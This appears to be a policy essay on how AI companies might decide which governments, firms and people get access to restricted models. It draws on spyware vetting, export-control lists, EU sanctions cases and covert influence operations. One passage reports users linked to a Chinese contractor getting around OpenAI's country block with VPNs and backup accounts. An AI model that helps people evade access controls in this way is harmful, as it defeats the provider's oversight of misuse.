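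The 11 countries offer a rough test of which records would have warned a supplier. They were Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Hungary, India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Togo and the United Arab Emirates. The dataset of online influence campaigns by Martin and colleagues attributes foreign campaigns to only Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so a supplier who refused every state with such a record would still have sold to the other nine. Freedom House's ratings, which were among NSO's nine indexes, would have given a better warning. Its 2021 edition rated six of the 11 "not free", five "partly free" and none "free". This comparison leaves out customers who used Pegasus properly but whom each test would have excluded. NSO also adopted its vetting procedure only in April 2020, so it had chosen many of its customers in the 11 countries under looser rules.

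Democracies misused spyware too. The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) reports that NSO sold to 22 agencies in 14 EU member states. It found illegitimate use of spyware in at least four members, Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. The Greek scandal mainly concerned a different product, Predator, but the other three countries had bought NSO's Pegasus. Investigators therefore found misuse in three of the 14 EU countries that bought Pegasus, or about 21 per cent, although most vetting systems would rank these countries as safe. The true share may well be higher, because some governments cited national security and refused to discuss their use of spyware.

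NSO preferred a different measure, writing in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. Even if that figure is right, it counts phones rather than customers and leaves out victims who never learned of the attack. A gatekeeper decides on one recipient at a time, so the share of recipients that misuse access matters more. NSO suspended or dropped six customers in 2022 and 2023, equal to about a tenth of the 60 it had reported in 2021.

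NSO seldom discovered misuse itself. All but one of the reports it examined in 2020 came from outsiders such as journalists and human rights groups. It said it could not see in real time whom its customers targeted, although their systems kept tamper-proof logs that customers had to hand over in an investigation. Court filings in a lawsuit by WhatsApp, the messaging service, later raised doubts about how small NSO's role was. Citing testimony from NSO employees, WhatsApp argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO maintained that only its customers operated Pegasus.

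Commercial and diplomatic pressure made it harder to keep out bad customers. The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had cut off Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's murder but restored its access the following year, with encouragement from the Israeli government. It also reported that Israel had blocked a sale to Ukraine for fear of angering Russia. Neither decision seems to have depended on how likely the buyer was to abuse the software. The European Parliament's inquiry found similar failures in Europe's own export controls. According to its full report (2023), companies exported spyware from EU countries to undemocratic governments "in blatant violation of EU export rules".

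NSO's figures also leave out the people its customers spied on. Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* criticised the company for ignoring remedies for victims. NSO says its customers require confidentiality, so it cannot tell a victim what happened or even confirm that a government was its customer. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether NSO cut off the worst offenders or only the least profitable ones.

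### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, tried to avoid NSO's problems with a simpler rule. In 2021 one of its executives said that non-democratic governments "would never be customers", according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Il manifesto reported that its chairman later described its customers as a select group of democracies, mainly the United States and its allies; Italy easily met these criteria.

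On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp told some 90 people that they had been targeted with Graphite, Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of an organisation that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones. Its report *Graphite Caught* (2025) stated with high confidence that Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist had also been targeted. The same attacking account appeared in the logs of both journalists' phones, so the researchers concluded that a single Paragon customer, which they did not identify, was responsible.

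In June 2025, the Italian parliament's committee on the intelligence services confirmed that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, but it could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. According to *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*, the committee found that the surveillance of the activists was legal and had government approval, because it concerned irregular immigration and national security rather than their activism. A supplier that allows only "lawful" use would have to accept that finding or rely on its own judgement instead of the parliamentary committee's.

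Paragon offered to check the logs of the Italian systems to help find out who had targeted Cancellato. Italy's intelligence services refused because they thought exposing their work to a foreign company would damage their standing with other services. The committee said it had queried Paragon's databases directly and considered that equivalent. Both sides say the contract is over. Paragon told the newspaper Haaretz that it had ended the contract itself, but the Italian services denied that the decision was one-sided. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* also gives the Cancellato affair as the reason.

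After the contract ended, a fifth confirmed target, the political adviser Francesco Nicodemo, went public in November 2025, according to Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on a New Paragon Infection in Italy* (2025). Selling only to democracies may still exclude many worse customers, but that rule doesn't help a seller choose among democracies or decide which of a democracy's agencies should have the tool.

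### Rules for governments that buy spyware

The US government tried to change the spyware market as a buyer. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses certain risks. His officials said at the time that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 US government employees abroad.

The order has two sets of criteria, and an agency must avoid a product if credible information shows a significant risk under either. The security criteria cover spyware that a foreign government or person has used against US government devices, and suppliers that misuse customers' data or are controlled by a foreign government spying on the United States. The criteria on improper use cover spyware that a foreign government has used to suppress journalists, activists or dissidents, or has used against Americans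 without legal authority. They also cover suppliers that sell to governments with a documented practice of systematic political repression.

A spyware company can therefore lose American business because of what its other customers did. Under the order, agencies are to consider whether the company knew or should have known of the risk, and whether it has since cancelled the relevant contracts or taken other steps that outsiders can verify. This gives suppliers a financial reason to vet customers and drop bad ones, which NSO's own rules could not do. The head of an agency can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

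In late 2024 the White House paused a contract between Paragon and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, to review it under the order. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025 without publishing its reasons. President Trump had not revoked the order by January 2026, and it was still an obstacle for NSO, which was seeking American customers while on a US trade blacklist. But the order leaves agencies to assess the spyware they want to use, and the public cannot tell how strictly they apply the order.

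Britain and France have led a wider effort, the Pall Mall Process, since February 2024. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported. The code asks them to control exports with human rights in mind, to limit their own use of hacking tools to lawful and necessary purposes, and to put that use under independent oversight. It also encourages them to favour responsible suppliers and to help victims. Greece and Italy were among its supporters. They could have joined to reform or merely to look responsible, and supporting the code is weak evidence of either because it has no body to check compliance.

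Companies can use the process in the same way. NSO advertised its participation in its January 2026 report, when the code had been in place for nine months but was still voluntary. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* reports civil society groups' warnings that spyware makers are using such initiatives to clean up their reputations.

### What carries over to AI models

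A supplier loses control of a missile once it is delivered, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can watch how a recipient uses the model and withdraw access. Such a company can therefore risk giving access to some recipients that an arms exporter should refuse. Spyware falls in between. NSO could cut off a customer and limit the countries in which Pegasus worked, but by its own account it could not see whom the customer was targeting. This was partly because intelligence agencies insisted on secrecy, and they are likely to ask AI companies for the same.

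Paragon's dispute with Italy suggests that suppliers should secure the right to inspect logs before they grant access. By the time Paragon asked, the Italian services had strong reasons to refuse, and the company could do no more than end a contract that had already served its purpose. An AI company that installs a model on a government's own network would be in much the same position.

Outsiders may also be less able to catch the misuse of AI than of spyware. Citizen Lab could identify Graphite because it left traces on victims' phones and contacted servers that the researchers had already linked to Paragon. Apple and WhatsApp could warn the targets. If a state uses a restricted model to find an unknown software flaw and then writes its own attack, the victim's computer may show no sign that a model was involved. Journalists and researchers discovered most of the misuse of NSO's spyware.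 AI companies can't count on the same help, so they will depend more on their own monitoring.

Refusing a government may also achieve less when other suppliers are willing to sell. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. A customer that NSO turned down could often try one of its competitors. Fewer companies make the most capable AI models, so they should find it easier to keep refusing a state together, but only while the models they restrict remain clearly better than those the state can get elsewhere.

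## When may a state's record be held against a company or a person, and on what proof?

Most applicants for restricted models are companies or individuals. A software firm in Shenzhen or an Iranian engineer in Toronto may have no record of propaganda, so a gatekeeper who refuses them over a government's conduct needs some link between the applicant and that government. The link may be propaganda work done for the state under contract, state ownership, a law obliging the applicant to help the state's intelligence services, or merely shared nationality. Contract work shows the most about the applicant, and nationality shows the least.

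### Propaganda contractors

A firm that ran false accounts for a government has a record of its own. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes a likely example. OpenAI judged that a group of users was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users posed as Americans and produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

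They used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on China, and one of their work reports recommended lifelike personas and backup accounts to survive Facebook's enforcement. If OpenAI is right, the company obtained a service it was not allowed to have and used it to deceive people. Regardless of one's view of its clients, that is good evidence of how it would treat a restricted model's terms.

But OpenAI did not name the company, so another developer could not identify it from the report if the firm applied for a cyber model. The report also covers a second group of users, whose prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. It linked the group to accounts that had falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data was compromised, so it was investigating a campaign against itself. A gatekeeper who guessed the group's employer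 and refused it access would be acting on very little evidence.

A contract counts most against the managers who signed it and the staff who knowingly carried it out. It counts less against an engineer in another department, and hardly at all against someone who was deceived, as Dark Clark's local researchers apparently were.

### Ownership and compelled cooperation

State ownership shows who can give a company orders, but not what orders they have given. A broadcaster that a government funds to present its views abroad differs from a water company whose shares belong to a state pension fund. A gatekeeper can ask who appoints the managers and whether any outside agency could use the company's accounts.

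Laws on cooperation with intelligence services are weaker evidence about a particular applicant because they cover every company in the country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also compels cooperation, by letting the government order communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. An assessment therefore has to consider how much a country's law can demand and whether a company can fight an order in an independent court, not only whether such a law exists.

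In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in some countries, including China, to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of those countries, wherever they operate. Companies from those countries had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that the law in authoritarian countries can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

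In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi, for example, had its headquarters in China, its legal registration in the Cayman Islands and two subsidiaries in the United States. Under Anthropic's rule, an American subsidiary that Xiaomi mostly owns cannot use Claude, even if Anthropic does not suspect it of anything.

That makes the rule fairly easy to apply and closes an obvious loophole. It could also cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Besides addressing security concerns, Anthropic wanted to stop these companies from using its models to build competing ones.

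A threshold based on share ownership can miss who controls a company. At Xiaomi, the largest shareholder held 30 per cent of the ordinary shares, yet he and another founder had three quarters of the votes. A state that wants a company to pass the ownership test can take a 45 per cent stake with the right to appoint directors, or have a trusted person hold the shares for it. Anthropic's wording also covers other forms of control, but Anthropic would have to discover them.

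The US government has a similar but narrower rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and other parties to whom nobody may send specified American goods or technology without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule therefore applies only where officials have already found some reason to distrust the owner, whereas Anthropic's rule treats every owner from an unsupported country alike. A company restricted only because of its owner could also ask BIS for an exemption.

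That extension has been suspended since November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked this to trade relations between the two countries. China has a counterpart, the unreliable entity list, to which it added 11 American entities in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Beijing, citing trade talks, prolonged its own suspension by two months from 10 November. Neither government suggested that the companies' behavior had improved, so an AI company that relies on a government's list will also be relying on decisions that government makes for diplomatic reasons.

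### Nationality

A company's nationality usually means the location of its headquarters. In November 2026 the US government extended its controls on advanced chips to data centres that rent out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), such chips now require a licence in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country.

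Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued against a blanket ban on such rentals to China. They thought American providers would lose business and China would be pushed to rely on its own providers. They proposed instead that providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do, report high-risk customers and refuse particular entities. These checks take more work than looking up where a company is headquartered, but they give a gatekeeper information about the customer itself.

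The security argument for holding a state's record against an individual is that the state may pressure them. A government can threaten an engineer's parents at home or refuse to renew a passport, and even someone with a spotless record may give in. A gatekeeper can't observe such threats, but it can check a passport in minutes, so nationality serves as a proxy for exposure to them. The directive of 12 June 2026 used nationality this way.

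A nationality ban can miss most misusers, as it does in a hypothetical case. Suppose 11,000 people apply for access. Of these, 1,000 are citizens of a rival state, and 1 per cent of them (10) would pass access to its intelligence service. Of the other 10,000, 0.2 per cent (20) would do the same, for money or out of conviction. The rival's citizens are five times as likely to misuse access, yet banning them stops only 10 of the 30 misusers and shuts out 990 people who would have done nothing wrong. Under the threshold formula for access, a 1 per cent chance of misuse justifies refusal only if the model is as dangerous as one that could help design a pathogen. Few people need such a model, so a gatekeeper can investigate each of them.

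The ban would also work less well over time because the rival's intelligence service could recruit people with other passports. John Mark Dougan, whose leaked files tied him to the Russian operation Storm-1516, is a former deputy sheriff from Florida. The Council of the European Union (2025) listed that job as his function when it sanctioned him in December 2025. A check of nationality alone would not have flagged him, and American officials cannot put a US citizen on the Entity List.

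Front organisations can pass as legitimate just as easily. A state can register a company in a neutral country, hire local staff and build an honest-looking website, or it can copy a real organisation's identity, as in Anthropic's UAE case. A person can also use an editor's title to hide another job. A draft of the EU's 2024 sanctions list by the Council of the European Union included Artem Kureev among the first people listed. He was an editor-in-chief and also an officer of Russia's Federal Security Service.

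BIS has two tools against front companies, and a gatekeeper could copy both. *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets BIS warn an exporter that a particular customer may be a shell company for a listed one. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for example when several listed companies share it. An AI company could check its applicants for shared addresses, payment details and devices, which are harder to change than a company's name.

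A nationality ban is also unfair to people who oppose their government. A ban on Chinese citizens would cover the staff of the contractor in OpenAI's report, but also dissidents abroad like those the contractor harassed. People could escape the ban only by changing citizenship, which may take a decade.

The law may not protect applicants who are refused because of their nationality. RT France, a broadcaster owned by a Moscow association, argued that the EU had banned it because of its Russian ownership. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the EU General Court replied that the EU treaty's ban on nationality discrimination applies to citizens of one member state who are treated worse than those of another. It added that the EU had acted because of who controlled the company and what it had done, and that ownership was not the only ground. A gatekeeper who refuses an applicant on nationality alone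 could not argue that it had other grounds.

Excluding people by nationality would also deprive AI companies of skilled researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A company that barred Chinese citizens from a restricted model might exclude some of the people best able to make it safe.

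Suspicion alone may drive people away. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage, which also led to charges against academics over undisclosed ties to China. The department ended the programme in 2022, and its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said the initiative had fed a perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with links to China.

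### The Entity List

Governments that restrict a company because of its ties to a state have to meet some standard of proof. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials could meet this standard with a shipping document showing that the company supplied a missile factory, but not with a general suspicion of Chinese companies.

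The rule allows one kind of state conduct to count directly against a company. If a government keeps preventing American officials from checking how a company uses American goods, BIS may list the company, even if the company would welcome the inspection. This is hard on the company, but BIS cannot verify its claims. An AI company would have a similar reason to refuse an applicant whose government forbids outsiders to inspect the applicant's logs.

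Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, votes on each proposal within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. It can add a name by majority vote but remove one only by unanimous vote. A department that loses the vote can appeal to higher committees and eventually to the president.

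A listed company has fewer options. It can ask in writing for removal, and the same committee decides. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but need not explain it. To succeed, the company must show that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that the risk has gone. BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list every year.

The voting rules are reversed for foreign companies that the government trusts to receive certain goods without individual licences. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve such a company but only a majority to remove it. In both cases, one doubtful department can block a decision to trust a company. That is reasonable when granting access to a very dangerous model, but harder to defend when officials have listed a company by mistake, because one department can block the correction.

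### RT France and the EU's sanctions

The RT France case is especially relevant because the EU was responding to propaganda. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the European Union banned several Russian state outlets from broadcasting in the EU. RT France sued, and the court asked whether the ban had a "sufficiently solid factual basis", meaning that specific and concrete evidence had to support at least one adequate reason for the ban.

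The Council had to show that Russia's leadership controlled RT France and that the channel had spread propaganda for the war. On control, it pointed out that almost all of the parent association's funding came from the Russian state budget. It also cited the editor-inchief of the RT network, who had described RT as representing the country and as an "information arm" for use in wartime. When the judges asked RT France at the hearing what law or public document guaranteed its editorial independence, it could not name one.

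As evidence of propaganda, the Council submitted articles from before the invasion and broadcasts from its first four days. Guests called the attack defensive, and one claimed that Ukraine no longer legally existed as a state. Presenters seldom challenged them. RT France replied that it had also shown other views and that the French regulator had never penalised it. The court found that the coverage as a whole was one-sided and that the lack of penalties was irrelevant.

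The ban on RT France's broadcasts restricted free expression, so it needed more than factual evidence to support it. It also had to have a basis in law, leave the essence of that freedom intact, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The court thought milder steps, such as an on-screen warning, would have been less effective. It noted that RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and broadcast outside it.

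In *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, Baade considers the international prohibition of propaganda for war the only viable justification for the ban on RT France's broadcasts. If he is right, the judgment gives little support for penalising ordinary slanted news. The ban was also a response to what RT France had broadcast, and the evidence had no bearing on whether it would misuse a model that finds software flaws. A gatekeeper can learn more from how the Council proved its case than from the outcome.

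In October 2024 the EU created sanctions that cover much more of the propaganda business. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024) lets the Council freeze the assets of anyone who plans, directs, supports or otherwise facilitates "information manipulation and interference" attributable to the Russian government. The manipulation must also threaten democracy, stability or security in the EU or elsewhere. The Council can add people who are merely "associated with" those responsible, which could cover a contractor, its financier and perhaps its web host. The regulation defines terms such as "funds" but not "information manipulation", so it is unclear what separates manipulation from persuasion.

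Nobody may provide funds or economic resources to those on the EU sanctions list, and the regulation defines resources to include intangible assets that can be used to obtain money, goods or services. An account with a powerful AI model might qualify, so a gatekeeper covered by EU law should check the list before granting one. But these sanctions cover only activity linked to Russia, and a contractor that did the same work for another government would not be listed, so for most applicants, being absent from the list means little.

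### Xiaomi

On 14 January 2021 the US Department of Defense put Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from holding its shares. The department gave no reasons at the time. Xiaomi sued, and *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021) describes the two-page memo on which the listing rested. The memo contained two facts. A Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in AI and 5G, which modern armies also use.

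The US government accepted that the Chinese state neither owned nor controlled Xiaomi. It argued instead that the company was "affiliated" with China's military establishment, and said the word could mean having a common purpose or shared characteristics. On that reading, almost any successful Chinese technology company would qualify. The government also misquoted the law it was applying in its memo.

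American courts give officials extra leeway on national security, but the judge still found no rational connection between the two facts and the conclusion. He found that Xiaomi would probably win, and on 12 March he blocked the restrictions while the case continued. According to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*, the government then agreed to take the company off the list. The ruling established only that the department had not shown any military ties that met the legal definition, not that Xiaomi had none.

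| Measure | What officials must show | Hearing before the decision | Review afterwards | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe in harmful activity or a significant risk of it | Not provided for | A written request to the committee that decides on listings | None, but a yearly review |
| EU ban on RT France | Russian control and propaganda for the war, on a solid factual basis | Not required, because of the urgency | EU General Court | 31 July 2022 unless renewed |
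| US listing of Xiaomi | Ownership, control or affiliation as the law defines them, with substantial evidence | None | Federal court | None |

None of these standards comes close to the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The larger difference is who checks the evidence. The two pages on Xiaomi might have stood for years if a judge had not reviewed them. A company on the Entity List would struggle to bring a similar suit, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law Xiaomi mainly relied on.

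### What a refused applicant should get

AI companies, unlike government agencies, can generally turn away customers without following any of these procedures. But a refusal can do harm when only two or three companies make the best models, and a company that never hears from the applicants it refuses will repeat its mistakes. The case for fair procedure is even stronger in the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, where the US government also reviews applications.

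A refused applicant should first get written reasons. Having to send them exposes weak ones, such as those in the Xiaomi memo. The reasons can be short. An honest company that reads "We could not confirm who owns 40 per cent of your shares" knows what to provide, while a front learns only that someone looked at its ownership.

The applicant should also be able to respond before the decision becomes final. The EU court allowed the Council to ban RT France without a hearing because war had broken out. It compared the ban to freezing a bank account, which works only if the owner has no time to move the money. An applicant without access can't misuse the model while awaiting a decision, so the gatekeeper loses little by hearing the response first. If a current user comes under suspicion, the gatekeeper can suspend access immediately and hear the user's explanation afterwards.

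Someone who did not make the original decision should then be able to review it. The review need not take long. RT France filed its case on 8 March 2022 and got a judgment on 27 July. *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) describes the judgment as the Grand Chamber's first under the fast-track procedure. For a low-risk tier with thousands of applicants, review by a second employee who can reverse the refusal would probably be enough. For the most dangerous models, the reviewer should come from outside the company.

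Giving reasons can expose secret sources, and an exposed informant could be killed. But secrecy is often unnecessary. All the evidence that RT France spread propaganda was public, for example, and a gatekeeper with enough public evidence can leave any secret evidence out of its reasons.

Courts have found compromises for the remaining cases. President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with two Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person, who never sees it. A government that advises an AI company to refuse someone could let a cleared reviewer test its evidence in the same way. If the government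 won't, the company should give the advice less weight, though refusing may still be right for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

Finally, a refusal should expire. The RT France ban was due to end on 31 July 2022 unless the Council adopted it again, so the Council had to justify continuing it. The court relied on this when it called the ban temporary. *RT France v. Council* (2022), from the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, includes comments from two critics who objected that the Council had also tied the ban to the end of the war, which nobody could predict. The EU did keep renewing the ban, so an expiry date does not guarantee that a refusal will end.

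A gatekeeper might let refusals lapse after two years, or sooner if the applicant's ownership changes, and require a fresh application before granting access. This helps because a refusal then ends if the gatekeeper does nothing. A company that once ran false accounts for a ministry would have to show what it has done since. A company that the gatekeeper refused only because a state fund owned most of its shares could reapply as soon as the fund had sold them.

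## Can one standard apply to adversaries, allies and gatekeepers?

Investigators have traced covert influence operations to the United States and, less firmly, to France and Israel. These operations used much the same methods as Russia's and Iran's, so a gatekeeper that counts such operations against adversaries needs a reason to ignore them when an ally or its own government runs them. But the leading gatekeepers are American companies, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company can face serious consequences for limiting what its own government may do with its models.

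### American operations

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world for almost five years. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory called their activity the most extensive covert pro-Western activity that open-source researchers had yet examined. Meta's data covered 83 profiles, pages, groups and Instagram accounts, and Twitter's covered 146 accounts, some linked to an overt US government programme.

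The operators created fake personas with AI-generated faces and ran ten sham news outlets aimed at Central Asia. They praised American aid and condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their posts about Afghanistan peaked around the US deal with the Taliban in 2020 and the American withdrawal in 2021. The average tweet got only 0.49 likes, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

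At first the platforms named only countries of origin. Meta named the United States, and Twitter named the United States and Britain. In November 2022 Meta linked its part of the network to individuals associated with the US military. By then The Washington Post had reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered a review of the military's covert online work.

A campaign in the Philippines could have done far more harm. Reuters revealed in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) that the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos during the COVID-19 pandemic to cast doubt on Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first to become available in the country. Reuters found at least 300 of these accounts on X, and the campaign also reached Central Asia and the Middle East. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told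 Democracy Now! that officials in Washington feared they would "lose the Philippines" to Chinese influence. He also said that nobody can measure how many people the campaign deterred from getting vaccinated.

The Philippine health department asked for an investigation, according to *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (The Diplomat, 2024). A Philippine senator held a hearing, but witnesses she had asked for did not attend, according to the commentary *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (Modern Diplomacy, 2024). In July 2024 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had admitted to the Philippine government that it had made "missteps" and had questioned the safety of the Sinovac vaccine in messages to Filipinos. Few of the Russian or Iranian cases have evidence as strong as an admission by the state responsible.

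The newest American case is harder to classify. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes seven news sites that publish in languages from Arabic to Korean, the first of which started in 2023. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the Pentagon's first such sites from about 2008, pays for Google advertisements for all seven. Four also share tracking code with an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. DiResta cautions that this does not prove who commissioned the sites or controls their content.

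The sites had few followers but bought a large audience. Posts from their X accounts drew more than 67 million views, about 56 million of them for Entorno Diario, which covered Latin America. DiResta recovered 553 of its articles and found that about 70 per cent mentioned China, none of them favourably. She checked 42 articles and found only one major factual error. The slant came mainly from the choice of stories and from headlines that overstated the evidence.

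At least two of the seven sites carry a notice of US government funding, but they no longer name the military, and their social media profiles had no notice. Among the X users who questioned the network's posts, DiResta found only one who identified the US government as the funder. A site with such a notice is not fully covert, but most readers of a promoted post without one still don't know who is behind it. A gatekeeper should treat this incomplete disclosure as less serious than a fake account posing as a Filipino, and should judge a Russian site with the same kind of notice the same way.

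### French and Israeli cases

In December 2020 Facebook removed about 100 accounts, pages and groups that mainly targeted the Central African Republic and Mali, and linked them to people associated with the French military. On the same day it removed networks linked to Prigozhin's organisation. In the Central African Republic, the French and Russian operators had befriended each other's fake accounts, commented on their posts and accused each other of being fake.

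The French defence ministry said it could not attribute responsibility. Ten months later, the French armed forces published a doctrine for influencing opinion online. It at least disclosed that they do such work and under what limits, but it did not establish who had run the accounts in 2020.

The Israeli cases differ in how closely they are tied to the state. In 2019 Facebook banned Archimedes Group, a Tel Aviv company whose false accounts had targeted elections and politics in several African countries. Its pages had about 2.8 million followers. Facebook did not link the work to Israel's government. Evidence of a state link is stronger for Stoic, a marketing firm. According to The New York Times, Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs paid about $2 million for a Stoic campaign that urged American lawmakers, many of them Black Democrats, to support funding for Israel's military. The ministry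 denied involvement.

Citizen Lab reported in October 2025 that more than 50 fake accounts on X had urged Iranians to overthrow their government. During Israel's air strike on Evin prison in Tehran that June, the network posted an AI-generated video of the explosion so quickly that the researchers suspected advance knowledge. They thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor it closely supervised. They inferred this from timing and motive, as investigators often do when they attribute operations to Russia, and a gatekeeper should give such inferences the same weight in both cases.

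### Conduct alone

The simplest standard is to judge every applicant by what it has done. A false post about a vaccine deceives a reader in Manila equally, whether someone in Washington or Beijing wrote it. A rule that excused the gatekeeper's allies would also give rivals no reason to stop their own operations. The two camps also use similar methods. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found the pro-Western campaigns notable for their similarity to earlier ones by other actors.

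A standard based on conduct can still rank operations by severity. The Philippine campaign is among the most severe in the published record because it discouraged people from taking a vaccine during a deadly epidemic. It was worse than Bogus Bylines, in which operators apparently working from Iran invented journalists to place opinion articles. A gatekeeper that finds this ranking uncomfortable should ask whether it would object if the countries behind the two operations were swapped.

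The main weakness is that investigators scrutinise some countries more than others. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote in 2022 that research had overwhelmingly concentrated on authoritarian states. A gatekeeper that only counts published cases will therefore be too lenient on democracies. The gatekeeper could partly compensate by searching harder for evidence about applicants that few people have investigated. Judging only the operation also ignores any remedy that followed.

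### Form of government

The best argument for favouring democracies is that they have better means of discovering and stopping abuse. Reporters can publish leaks, courts can rule against ministers, and voters can remove a government. If these checks work, a democracy's exposed operation is more likely to have ended than an autocracy's, and a gatekeeper can reasonably expect democracies to misuse models less.

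The American cases support part of this. Former officials talked to Reuters, the 2022 report led the Pentagon to review its methods within weeks, and the newer sites don't appear to use false accounts for promotion. No Russian court or newspaper forced a comparable review of Doppelganger. But correction was incomplete, since the newer sites identify their sponsor less clearly than the old ones did. The Pentagon says it stopped its messages about vaccines in August 2021, almost three years before the public learned of them, so neither the press investigation nor voters' reaction to it can have ended the campaign. Reuters also reported that General Dynamics Information Technology, which had worked on the vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to provide influence services to the military.

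Democratic checks also protect a country's own citizens better than foreigners. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls President Obama reassuring Americans that a programme for collecting foreigners' messages did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified many documents, appointed independent experts to review its surveillance, and issued new safeguards. But the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

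This matters for information operations because their targets usually live abroad. The Filipinos the Pentagon deceived could not vote out the US government and had no practical way to question its officials. A gatekeeper should therefore give a recipient less credit for being a democracy when the concern is what it might do to foreigners than when the concern is what it might do at home.

It makes more sense to credit a government for checks that demonstrably worked than for being a democracy. The tests are whether an inspector, court or newspaper found the operation, whether it stopped, and whether anyone responsible lost a job or a contract. South Korea's inquiry into its intelligence service would score well. The Pentagon would score moderately, because its review and admission count in its favour but the new contract counts against it. Israel's denial over Stoic would score poorly. An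 autocracy could also earn credit this way, though it would find it hard to prove that an inquiry was independent.

### Alliance

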